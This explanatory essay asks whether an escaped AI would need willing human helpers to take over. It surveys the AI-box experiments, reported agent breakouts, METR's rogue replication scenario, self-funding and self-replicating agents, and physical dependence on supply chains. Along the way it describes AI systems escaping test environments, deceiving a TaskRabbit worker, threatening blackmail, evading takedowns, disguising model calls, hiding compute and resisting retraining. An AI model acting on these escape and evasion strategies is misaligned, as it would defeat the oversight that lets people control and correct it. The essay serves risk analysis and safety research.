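# Do willing human helpers still matter for AI takeover once open weights and autonomous agents exist?

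## What an escaped AI might need people for

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines an AI takeover as an event in which AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He distinguishes this from the worries that a group of people might use AI to seize power over everyone else and that the world might grow too complex for people to steer. One old reason to doubt that a takeover could happen is that software has no body, so it would need people to let it out of the laboratory, run it on their machines and act for it, and those people could refuse.

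Two developments have weakened the case that an AI would need human helpers. Anyone can now download capable AI models, so some AIs don't need to escape from a laboratory, and AI systems can carry out long tasks without human direction. Some writers conclude that human accomplices no longer determine whether a takeover succeeds. Others answer that chips, electricity and repairs still depend on people, or that an AI would still need helpers but would find them easily. Part of this disagreement is about facts, and part probably comes from using "human help" to cover very different things, such as a programmer unlocking a server for an AI and an engineer keeping a power station running.

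### The gatekeeper

In the older picture, the AI is confined to a closed computer and one person can let it out. A common proposal around 2002 was to run any advanced AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought an AI much smarter than a human would talk its way out. When people told him that nothing an AI said could make them release it, he offered to play the AI himself. Each of these AI-box experiments was a private online chat of at least two hours. The volunteer gatekeeper could decide beforehand to believe anything he liked, and only had to keep refusing to release the AI. If he did, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the first experiment, with Nathan Russell in March 2002, and $20 in the second, with David McFadzean that July.

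Both gatekeepers let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more games, against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he won. He won one, lost two and then stopped playing. Three releases in five games is a striking result for a human playing the part of a superhuman machine, but it is hard to learn much from it because the players kept everything except the outcomes secret. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

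Yudkowsky wrote down the rules after the second game, and they show more clearly what the older picture took for granted. Only the gatekeeper can release the AI, and he has the recognised right to do so as well as the physical ability. The AI wins only if he voluntarily lets it go. Tricking him into typing the words does not count, and neither does getting him to accept a blueprint or an internet connection that a real AI could obviously exploit. The person playing the AI may not offer real money. So the game covers only one way out, in which the AI recruits a knowing helper by conversation. Yudkowsky knew this excluded a lot, and noted that with lax enough security a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone.

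The game also excludes escapes in which the AI persuades nobody, and some AIs have since got past their barriers that way. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that an agent from a lab associated with Alibaba opened a hidden connection out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency, without instructions to do either. Dagens' *OpenAI security test fails as autonomous agent hacks Hugging Face* reports that in mid-2026 an OpenAI agent used a previously unknown security flaw to leave a closed test environment and attack the AI platform Hugging Face. Neither case amounts to an AI operating freely in the outside world. Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that breaking out and breaking in have already happened, but that full escape is still hypothetical, though perhaps near.

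### Weights, agents and worms

For an AI to escape, a file would have to leave its developer's control. The file contains the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has a copy and enough compute, meaning processors and time on them, can run the model. Engineers call this running inference. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, usually keep the weights secret, so those models are still confined in a sense.

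An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the risks of such a release as irreversible and international, and the built-in safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Once thousands of strangers hold copies, nobody can restrict access to the weights.

A model by itself only produces output. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a goal and a list of possible actions, the model writes down an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to a running record. The model then reads the updated record and chooses its next action. The legal researcher Joshua Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a chatbot can tell you the best train from Paris to London, while an agent will book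 you the ticket.

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and a botnet is a network of hijacked machines under common control, usually without their owners' knowledge. Both have long shown that software can spread and run on other people's hardware with no accomplice at the receiving end. A capable AI model is much larger than an ordinary worm and needs a powerful processor wherever it runs. But in a 2026 laboratory test covered in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, an open-weight model hacked its way along a chain of weakly defended machines and left a working copy on each. Copies that run without the authorisation of the people responsible for the model are called a rogue deployment.

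### Replication is not yet takeover

The idea of an AI that keeps itself going in this way got a definition and a set of tests in 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They called a system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it could do four things by itself:

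- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or whatever else it has got hold of, into extra compute;
- set up its weights and supporting software on fresh machines, and make itself better;
- notice when a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

The researchers left escape off the list because somebody might already have leaked or stolen the weights, and they wanted a threshold that would still be useful for judging the risk in that case. They then gave four simple agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, twelve tasks that they judged easier than real replication. These ranged from finding a password in a file system to phishing the university login of a student who had agreed to be the target. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Even so, people took part in the runs. When a model refused an unethical step, an overseer rewrote the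 refusal as a promise to continue, and overseers also played the phishing victim.

Those results are out of date, but the concept of autonomous replication is still used, usually in the slightly narrower sense of an AI obtaining compute, starting working copies of itself there and keeping them running without human help. An AI that manages this may have brought about a loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Takeover in Bales's sense requires far more. He distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, destroy people's capacity to build decent lives, or shut humanity out of the decisions that shape civilisation. An AI could have a few thousand copies of itself running on rented servers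 without doing any of these things.

### Five stages

Between the laboratory server and lasting independence lie five stages, and people have something different to contribute at each.

The gatekeeper picture describes the escape stage. The helper could be a gatekeeper, or an employee who copies secret weights onto a drive. With an open-weight model, the helper could be a stranger who removes the safeguards and tells an agent to survive and spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats one such individual as enough.

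An escaped model can't do anything until it is running on a computer, so the next stage is getting compute. A person could help by opening a cloud account in a real name, lending a payment card, completing an identity check or letting the model run on a home computer.

An escaped AI might need people to keep it running. Bills fall due, disks fail, and a hosting company or the police may eventually investigate. A helper could pay the bills, replace the disks, keep a spare copy offline and lie to the investigators.

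The fourth stage is acting in the physical world, such as collecting a parcel, wiring up a machine, doing laboratory work or turning up at somebody's door. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a rogue AI would have to rely on humans for such tasks, and on human industry for energy and hardware, until robots become as dexterous and common as people.

The last step is keeping chips and power supplied without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls an AI population that can do this self-sufficient, because it could keep copying itself even if every human died. The supply chain runs from quartz mines through wafers and lithography machines to data centres and power stations. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee added less obvious jobs, such as climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable.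 People could help an AI become self-sufficient by building the robots and factories that would make human workers unnecessary. Cotra thinks an AI might manipulate or coerce some people into doing this.

These stages need not come in order. An AI might hire a courier long before it had a secure place to run, and a takeover could happen before the last stage. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. They could not kill everybody, though, because they would not survive either. Bales argues that an AI's dependence on human labour also gives it a motive to control people, whereas a system that could do everything better itself would gain little from that labour. On his account, a takeover that runs through power over people requires an AI capable enough to get that power but still limited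 enough to benefit from it. He leaves open whether any AI would ever fall in that range.

### Kinds of helper

A willing helper, or accomplice, knowingly aids an AI acting outside human control. The motive could be conviction, attachment, malice or money. An unwitting helper aids such an AI without knowing it.

A paid helper may be willing or unwitting. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website on which AI agents hire people for errands. One agent advertised for somebody to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Whoever took that job knew that an AI had placed the order, but could hardly check whether David existed or was in charge of the AI. So a worker can know that their employer is an AI without knowing that it is rogue. An agent can also split a plan into pieces, so that one person rents storage space, another buys tickets to a sports event, and neither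 has grounds for suspicion. Criminal law calls such a person an "innocent agent". Krook notes that a worker who suspects something and deliberately avoids asking may lose that protection, since a court can treat wilful ignorance as a guilty mind. In terms of what an AI needs, that worker still belongs with the unwitting ones, because the AI can use them without winning them over.

A helper can be paid and deceived at once. The usual example is a 2023 test in which GPT-4 engaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 replied with a cover story. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that researchers supplied the budget, a person operated the browser, and a human suggested and facilitated the handoff, although newspapers presented the episode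 as an AI spontaneously hiring and fooling a human. The episode shows that a stranger will do the job for a fee and a plausible story, but it is poor evidence that the model could have arranged it alone.

Coerced helpers fit neither definition well. Krook mentions an experiment in which an AI system threatened to expose a user's affair. A person who gives in to such a threat may know that an AI is making it, so they are not unwitting, but they are not willing either. An AI with no sympathisers could still coerce people into helping. Bales doubts that force would always be the best method, because people under attack tend to retaliate, perhaps with other AI systems on their side, and an AI might get the same labour more safely by paying for it.

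By far the largest group would never deal with the AI. Grid operators, data-centre technicians, cable crews and chip-factory staff would sustain an escaped AI by doing their usual jobs, which they would keep doing because hospitals and banks rely on the same power and cables. They would be unwitting helpers too, though the AI would not need to hire, fool or threaten them.

### When a helper is decisive

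Willing helpers are decisive at a given stage if removing all of them, while everyone else acted as before, would change the outcome of that stage. A willing helper can be useful to an AI, or save it a month, without being decisive.

Whether an escaped AI needs willing helpers can change from one stage to the next. Suppose a shopkeeper has an open-weight agent running the accounts, and it starts, unasked, to copy itself elsewhere. It needs no willing helper to get out, because its weights are already on a public website. But if it cannot break into other machines, and every company that rents out processors requires a live video check it cannot pass, it needs one person willing to show their face to get compute. Once the copies are running, they depend on thousands of power workers, but none of these workers is a willing helper, because none knows the copies exist. If the news comes out and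 the workers can tell which building to cut off, anyone who knowingly keeps the power on becomes a willing helper, and whether the copies stay running depends on how many such people there are.

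## The view that no accomplice is needed

An AI whose weights are already on a public website does not have to get past a gatekeeper. Some writers think it could also find compute and stay online without a willing helper. Qu, Zhao and colleagues make the fullest case in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026). They call an AI system self-sovereign if it can keep itself running by acquiring and spending its own resources, without continuing human involvement, and they think such agents are possible in the near term. *On the Loose*, a 2026 essay that uses their term, calls such agents inevitable.

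The case rests on five premises:

1. Anyone can get capable weights, so nobody has to let the model out, and nobody can call the copies back.
2. An agent built on those weights can earn or steal more than it costs to run.
3. It can buy compute with that money, or seize compute that belongs to someone else.
4. Each copy can start further copies, faster than people find and remove them.
5. When platforms and police change their methods, the agent can change its own.

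If all five are true, AIs can get loose and stay running with only unwitting helpers, such as hosting companies and paying customers.

The premise about weights is the most secure, at least for models that developers have already published. It doesn't cover frontier models with secret weights or explain why an agent would try to survive. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer gives the agent a goal such as long-term survival or steady revenue, which takes one person. *On the Loose* argues that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any long-term goal may have reason to protect its money, compute and copies, because losing them would make the goal harder to achieve.

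### Paying its own way

Qu and colleagues state the money premise as a break-even condition. Over some period, such as a week, the agent's expected revenue has to cover the costs of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent would have trouble getting a bank account because it has no legal identity. But a cryptocurrency wallet belongs to whoever holds its secret key, so a program can own one, and some companies that sell model access or servers already accept cryptocurrency.

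There is little evidence that agents can meet the condition. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, and a claimed running cost of about one dollar an hour for one cheap model. Running an agent continuously at that price would cost $168 a week, so this kind of blogging would barely support one copy, before any other costs. On a benchmark of real freelance projects, the best agents of late 2025 finished 2.5% to a professional standard. Agents can almost certainly do more now, but better ones may also cost more to run. Qu and colleagues note a lack of good benchmarks that measure earnings and costs together.

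Some agents already support themselves financially, to some degree. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue cryptocurrency tokens to fund themselves and breed successors. Some lines have survived under market pressure and others have died out. The agents run inside a sealed part of the processor, which prevents even the person who launched them from reading their keys or signing in their place. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* concludes that no party involved can stop such an agent. That seems too strong for an agent on a single machine, because the machine's owner can still switch it off. Qu and colleagues also point out that most agents of this type depend on selling memecoins, so one change in a platform's rules could ruin them.

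*On the Loose* expects ordinary online work to pay badly for a different reason. If many agents compete for the same odd jobs, they will bid the price down until it barely covers their compute. Crime pays better at least sometimes, and the essay guesses that many self-sovereign agents would turn to it. They could steal, or blackmail people over affairs and other secrets found in public and hacked data. Qu and colleagues expect even agents launched for harmless purposes to drift toward crime if illegal work keeps earning more.

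They respond to doubts about income by arguing that an agent needs only one narrow trade that pays, not a general ability to earn, and that it can work on and off. This reasonably supports the claim that such an agent could exist, but it gives less reason to expect many of them, because a narrow trade quickly becomes crowded.

### Outrunning the takedowns

If an agent funds itself but runs in one place, its host can shut it down however much money it has. Qu and colleagues describe this as the agent's weak point. The agent gets around it by renting another machine, sending over its code, keys and memory, and starting a second copy that can also earn money and copy itself. The agent's survival then depends on whether new copies appear faster than people remove old ones.

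Made-up numbers illustrate how sensitive growth is to survival time. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts a new one every ten days and lasts twenty days before someone removes it. If both rates stay constant, the population doubles about every two weeks. If defenders cut average survival to five days, it halves about every week. Even with twenty-day survival, a line that starts from one copy dies out half the time, because that copy may be removed before it has reproduced enough. A line that starts from ten copies dies out about once in a thousand times.

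The rates would not stay constant. Every new copy looks for customers or victims in the same places as the others, so income per copy falls as numbers rise, and defenders learn to spot them. The premise about adaptation is meant to address this. A fully self-sovereign agent would monitor its profits and bans, propose and test changes to its own methods, adopt them, and undo any that made things worse. Qu and colleagues concede that this is still unreliable and that self-modifying agents can break things that used to work.

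They also consider the objection that cloud companies and governments would prevent all this. They answer that central control affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out, because an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries. They add that rare things can matter, and cite early malware, botnets and blockchains as precedents. Botnets and blockchains are weaker precedents than they seem, because criminals run botnets and thousands of people are paid to keep blockchains going. In 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a large criminal malware network, and it was spreading again within a year because people rebuilt it. Abandoned worms are a better precedent, since some still turn up on unpatched machines years after their makers lost interest, although worms don't need money to run a large model.

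### METR's replication scenario

METR described a similar chain of events in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. It starts when a model's weights leave the developer's control, because the developer publishes them, a thief steals them or the model copies itself out.

The agents then need an income. METR's main example was business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and gets a company to send money to the wrong account. METR estimated that rogue agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It assumed the 5% to show how much money is available, not as a forecast. The estimate is for revenue, and this kind of fraud usually depends on people who let the money pass through their bank accounts, some knowingly and others because they have been deceived.

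To get compute, the agents would have to deal with sellers who expect a legal customer. METR thought shell companies could probably get them past basic identity checks. Failing that, they could buy gaming graphics cards in ordinary shops. METR estimated that these cards made up about 10% of the computing power then available for inference. To avoid shutdown, the agents could spread across many small hidden clusters. After talking to specialists, METR concluded that the agents could probably hide most of these clusters if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous.

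METR found no decisive barrier at any step, but the scenario still needs people to do physical work. Somebody has to unpack the graphics cards, plug them in and find a room with enough power for a few hundred of them. This could be a contractor who thinks the client is a small start-up, so the scenario may work without willing helpers.

METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority because it required too many things to be true at once. Developers would have to lose control of the models, and the rogue agents would have to be very capable and control enough compute to add to the danger from other sources. METR decided against building tests specifically for rogue replication and continued to measure general autonomy, which is relevant to this threat and several others.

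METR still took rogue replication seriously in November 2025, when its assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max named it as one of two main precursors to AI takeover. The other was AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold. METR thought the overall risk of takeover was probably low if AI systems could do neither, although it allowed for other routes.

METR judged it very unlikely that OpenAI's agents would reach rogue replication within six months, barring a break in the trend, and gave two reasons. First, replication would require longer tasks than the agents were likely to manage. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes. A deliberately aggressive projection put that figure at under 20 hours by the spring of 2026, and METR thought an expert would need longer than that just to set up a model to keep running through hardware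 failures. Second, agents do worse in messy real situations than on tests. They could solve hour-long programming problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and a rogue agent would also have police and fraud investigators working against it.

The six months are over, and the first reason now looks weaker. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that agents can rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take a person weeks. The second reason has held up better. The same report finds agents much weaker at tasks that require strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent, all of which are needed to hide from investigators. By mid-2026, agents seem to have had much of the technical skill the scenario needs, but their ability to stay hidden seems to have been in more doubt.

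In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent that hides on its developer's own computers skips most of the chain because it doesn't need to earn money or rent anything, but it does have to escape the developer's notice.

### Hardware the developer does not control

In the summer of 2026, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got onto the open internet. *On the Loose* stresses that the model ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, and that the agents made no attempt to copy its weights or find other compute. If everything else had failed, someone could have stopped the model by unplugging the right machine.

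Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, has described how an AI agent might prevent its developer from turning it off. In a story carried by Boston 25 News (September 2026), he imagines an agent willing to bend rules to reach its goal. It contacts a company that rents out AI processors and finds a way to run there, beyond its developer's control. The hosting company could turn it off but has no reason to, because either the agent is a paying customer or another customer is unknowingly paying its bill. The agent could then spread by hacking more machines or by getting hold of money such as Bitcoin.

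In this account, everyone who keeps the agent running helps unknowingly, so it supports the view that accomplices don't matter. But it also depends on those helpers not finding out. Aguirre says nobody could unplug the agent, but the hosting company could do so as soon as it learned what it was hosting. To keep running after that, the agent would already need another copy elsewhere.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the idea of models reappearing wherever people shut them down "completely unrealistic", because the smartest current models need massive data centres and very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, he added that an AI would need human help to increase its compute greatly, since advanced chips are scarce and governments restrict their export. This objection works well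 against a large population of frontier models, but less well against smaller open-weight models, one of which has already copied itself along a chain of machines in a laboratory. It also doesn't show that the humans must know they are helping an AI, because a company that rents out processors will serve any customer who pays.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the threat more seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that within six to twelve months a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News that the internet has no central switch and no single operating system to compromise. That counts against a takeover of the whole internet, but a botnet can survive without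 controlling nearly that much.

### Agents that copy only their text files

Hardware is an obstacle mostly because the weights are so large. A 2026 essay, *Personality Self-Replicators*, describes agents that copy themselves without copying the weights. Its example is OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from the others by a few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, that contain its character, instructions and notes. The program is free to download and uses a commercial model over the internet for the agent's reasoning.

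Copying such an agent is easy. In the essay's harmless example, a user named Alice tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her login at a hosting company to create a server, downloads OpenClaw onto it, copies its own files there and starts the program. Alice now has two agents with the same character and aims. Even with a megabyte of notes, the upload takes about a second on a slow home connection. Uploading the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model, roughly a terabyte, would take more than nine days at the same speed.

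The new copy needs only a small server, which some companies provide for free. It must also pay for its calls to the model, and the essay suggests it could get the money through gig work, scams, donations or crypto tokens. A reader's comment on the essay explains why such agents might make many copies of themselves. An agent could give one copy enough money for 500 million tokens, the small chunks of text by which providers charge, or give a hundred copies enough for five million each. Because current agents are bad at keeping money, splitting it among a hundred copies is safer.

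One objection is that the company whose model runs these agents can cut them off. If Anthropic or OpenAI learns to recognise the agents and refuses their calls, the text files can't do anything on their own. The essay accepts that this would partly work. In the discussion below it, the writer adds that open-weight models were still too poor at long tasks in early 2026, so the few companies with good enough models were in a very powerful position to intervene.

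On this view, an agent that is cut off from its model can switch to another. Its files work with any provider, and it could disguise its requests by splitting them up. As a last resort, it could use an open-weight model, which no developer can withdraw. One commenter concludes that nobody could then stop such an agent by cutting off its model.

That conclusion depends on where the open-weight model runs. If the agent pays another company to run it, that company can refuse its requests, though the agent can choose among many providers. If the agent runs the model on hardware it has rented or hijacked, it has to move a large set of weights and supply the computing power to run them, so it loses the advantage of being small. *Personality Self-Replicators* itself expects the two kinds of replication to merge as open-weight models improve. Wherever the model runs, the agent's abilities would drop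 to those of the model it fell back on.

A half-hearted crackdown could make matters worse, which another commenter compares to antibiotic resistance. If companies remove most of these agents and then stop, the ones left are those that could already change provider or hide their calls, and they no longer have to compete with the rest. The essay still rates the danger well below that of models that copy their own weights, and compares these agents to computer viruses, which waste a great deal of people's money and time but do not threaten civilisation.

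### From survival to power

The five premises concern escape and persistence, and the argument is fairly strong for those two stages. It is weakest on income and concealment, but agents are improving at much of what both require. Anyone who thinks an AI could never survive outside a laboratory without a willing human helper has to explain which premises will stay false, and for how long.

Qu and colleagues say that centralised control affects only how common these agents are. This is a good reason to think that some would survive, but an AI trying to disempower humanity would need to do more than survive in small numbers. Even the botnet that Amodei fears would run on machines that other people own, house and supply with electricity. It could do enormous damage to those machines and still be unable to replace any of them.

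People who hold this view still expect an AI to use humans for physical tasks. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to hire workers through sites such as RentAHuman, and imagine one that runs a drug business and uses human contractors to distribute the drugs. Those contractors could be unwitting helpers. But a courier who will carry a package for money has not agreed to help overthrow a government, and none of the five premises explains how an AI would get from the first kind of help to the second.

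## The view that physical dependence keeps people decisive

An AI running on half the world's computers still could not do physical repairs. Computers wear out, and the power stations that supply them need staff, fuel and spare parts. An AI that killed the workers who provide these, or turned them against it, would lose its electricity. Some writers conclude that people will keep the upper hand over any AI for as long as it needs them for this work, however far its copies spread.

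The research group AI Impacts makes this argument most bluntly in *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society). It responds to Yudkowsky's 2022 description of losing to a superior AI, in which everybody on Earth drops dead in the same second, and argues that the AI would probably lose too. The processors that run large models last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains anyone has built, with a few key companies at each step, scattered around the world. Much of those companies' knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and rivals have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed everyone would therefore have working chips for a few years at best, and the power might fail long before that.

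A very capable AI could perhaps work out how to do all of this alone, but AI Impacts replies that it would then be staking its whole future on skills it had never tried. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its aims. A reader commented that the essay misses obvious partial solutions because it never tries to see the problem from the AI's side. One is for the AI to let people arrange the practice. If companies hand their factories and power stations over to AI to save money, it can learn the work in full view without giving anyone a reason for alarm.

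### Lee's obstacles and Cotra's replies

Cotra and Lee spent much of their 2026 debate on how hard it would be for machines to take over this work. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median guess is fifty years.

One of Lee's obstacles is tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that workers have. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

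Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems to do these jobs because automating them is profitable. The companies will use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward for what works. Cotra also argues that a generally intelligent AI could manage without that training by studying the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure that automating the remaining work in chip factories would be very profitable. He guessed that the factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people on because machines sometimes need fixing. Replacing those people would save their salaries but might not produce many more chips. Cotra replied that AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer they depend on, so there will be strong pressure to build more factories. Clara Collier,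 who chaired the debate, added that American plans to build them keep running into a shortage of trained people. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable and that companies will try to automate the work, though he suspected that workers' unwritten expertise might be the main bottleneck.

Cotra is probably right about where the industry is heading, but on-the-job training would not help an AI that came into conflict with people early, because that training requires a working factory and probably the engineers as well. Without the engineers, the AI would have to learn by experiment while its own hardware wore out. If Lee is right that people would need decades to relearn chipmaking, the AI would have to do it several times faster, with fewer working processors every year. It might get by with older chips that are easier to make, but it would then have to run on them.

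Robots are another obstacle. Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots come close to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. He also worries about cost and repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If the motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot will never pay for itself. Lee gives Starship, which makes small wheeled robots that deliver lunches, as a cautionary example. Six years before the debate, he watched the robots at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doesn't think the hardware needed any breakthrough.

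Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. If so, better AI would make existing robots far more useful without any change to their hands. She also doesn't think AI needs humanoid robots to become self-sufficient. Superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee concedes that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it could take decades.

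Lee's point about cost is largely commercial. An AI trying to survive could run its robots at a loss, as long as it repaired them faster than they broke. Lee partly concedes this, saying that if a thousand bodies were enough, an AI could get by with robots that failed every week by fixing or replacing them. But he thinks the real number is vastly larger, and that repairs at that scale would need factories, parts and more robots. An AI might not have to build all of these itself, though. RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns that a software update could turn millions of robots into bodies for a hostile AI.

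Lee's best argument is probably about the work that remains after most of a job has been automated. He expects companies to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of the work and to hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine, unloading the driverless truck or repairing whatever has broken. These tasks are spread all over the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and somebody else has to be in the crawl space where a cable needs connecting. The last few cases can also take a very long time to automate. Lee says that Waymo's driverless-taxi software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

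Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining physical tasks. She compares physical work with mental work, where programmers first automated a few easy tasks, such as arithmetic and chess, using a separate method for each. Models then learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of material. Robots may learn mining, maintenance and construction in a similar way. This is a reasonable guess, but a robot that drops a cable down a shaft has to retrieve it, which takes much longer than a model needs to rewrite a bad paragraph.

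She also asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which people with no special skills wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can, if people were willing, but hoped they wouldn't put up with it. This concedes a lot, because an AI could stop needing the engineers' expertise well before it stopped needing human physical labor, and unskilled workers are much easier to replace when they refuse.

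### Whether a dependent AI would attack

If Lee is right, a sensible AI has a reason to leave people alone for a long time. Users of the forum LessWrong argued about this in the comments on Lukas Gloor's *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024). One predicted that AIs slightly smarter than humans would at first be fairly safe, because they would have no bodies or legal rights and people could unplug any that went rogue. Researchers could therefore test them thoroughly without much fear of a catastrophic response. The commenter expected this period to last at least a few years, until factories were mass-producing dexterous robots.

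The commenter thought a rational AI of this kind would hold back even if it could persuade someone to make a deadly virus. The virus would probably leave some people alive, and the AI would need people to maintain the infrastructure it ran on. If the survivors caught the AI, they could shut it down, because it would lose any physical contest with them.

Another user, habryka, asked why robotics should be the obstacle at all. Habryka argued that an AI could have very large effects just by convincing people to do things, and might run companies the size of countries without any progress in robotics. Habryka also thought the infrastructure for a data centre or two was not all that complicated, and quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that solar panels would keep working without people and that hydroelectric and nuclear plants could run unattended for weeks or months. An AI could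 also prepare by storing energy or building its own facilities, and it would need only one working site to rebuild from. Habryka added that an AI making decent progress on software could probably develop new technologies and better robot controls within months or years, with no humans around.

Gwern's points are stronger for electricity than for chips. A solar panel can outlast the processor it powers by decades, but a working site can't make a replacement processor. Habryka's "months or years" would fit within the life of the existing hardware, so the plan is not absurd. But the AI would have to get from better robot controls to a chip factory before that hardware failed. That would be a desperate gamble for an AI that could instead wait for people to build the robots and factories. Gwern, too, wrote that such a strategy would almost certainly not be an AI's first choice.

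The two commenters disagreed less than it seemed. The one who trusted that people could unplug AIs accepted that AIs might cause localised disasters. Habryka thought that in most cases robots would reach human level before any AI could kill everyone, but objected to ruling out other possibilities in advance. A third commenter worried more about AIs gaining power than about them killing people. This commenter said an escaped AI could make money from business that AI companies avoid, such as cybercrime. Or it could stay hidden inside its developer and interfere with the training of the next model, which might then be capable enough to gain physical control. The commenter granted that the AI might be vulnerable until then, but said it could acquire weapons of mass destruction and threaten to use them to deter people from moving against it.

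The incentive argument applies only to an attack in which an AI with long-term goals knowingly destroys the people it relies on. AI Impacts admits that an AI might not have long-term goals, though it would then have less reason to seek power. An AI could also misjudge its own abilities, as people who start wars often do. And an AI that expected its developer to retrain or delete it next month would have little reason to wait, and might prefer a poor chance of success to none. An early attack still seems unlikely, but people's safety in the meantime would depend on the AI's judgement and prospects as well as on its need for human workers.

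### RAND's four requirements

Michael Vermeer led a 2025 RAND study of what an AI would need to wipe out humanity, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed, using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate.

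They found that it would be very hard but couldn't rule it out. People are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to keep going after the initial catastrophe and reach communities that had cut themselves off. Vermeer's team concluded that it would fail unless it had all of the following:

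- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over whatever it would use to do the killing, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it, because the killing would have to continue after society began to collapse.

The AI would need human help while it prepared, and would have to manage without it once the people around it were dying. Vermeer doesn't say the helpers would have to know what they were helping with. An AI that has to hide its actions would presumably hide them from most of its helpers too, so people who thought they were doing ordinary work might be enough.

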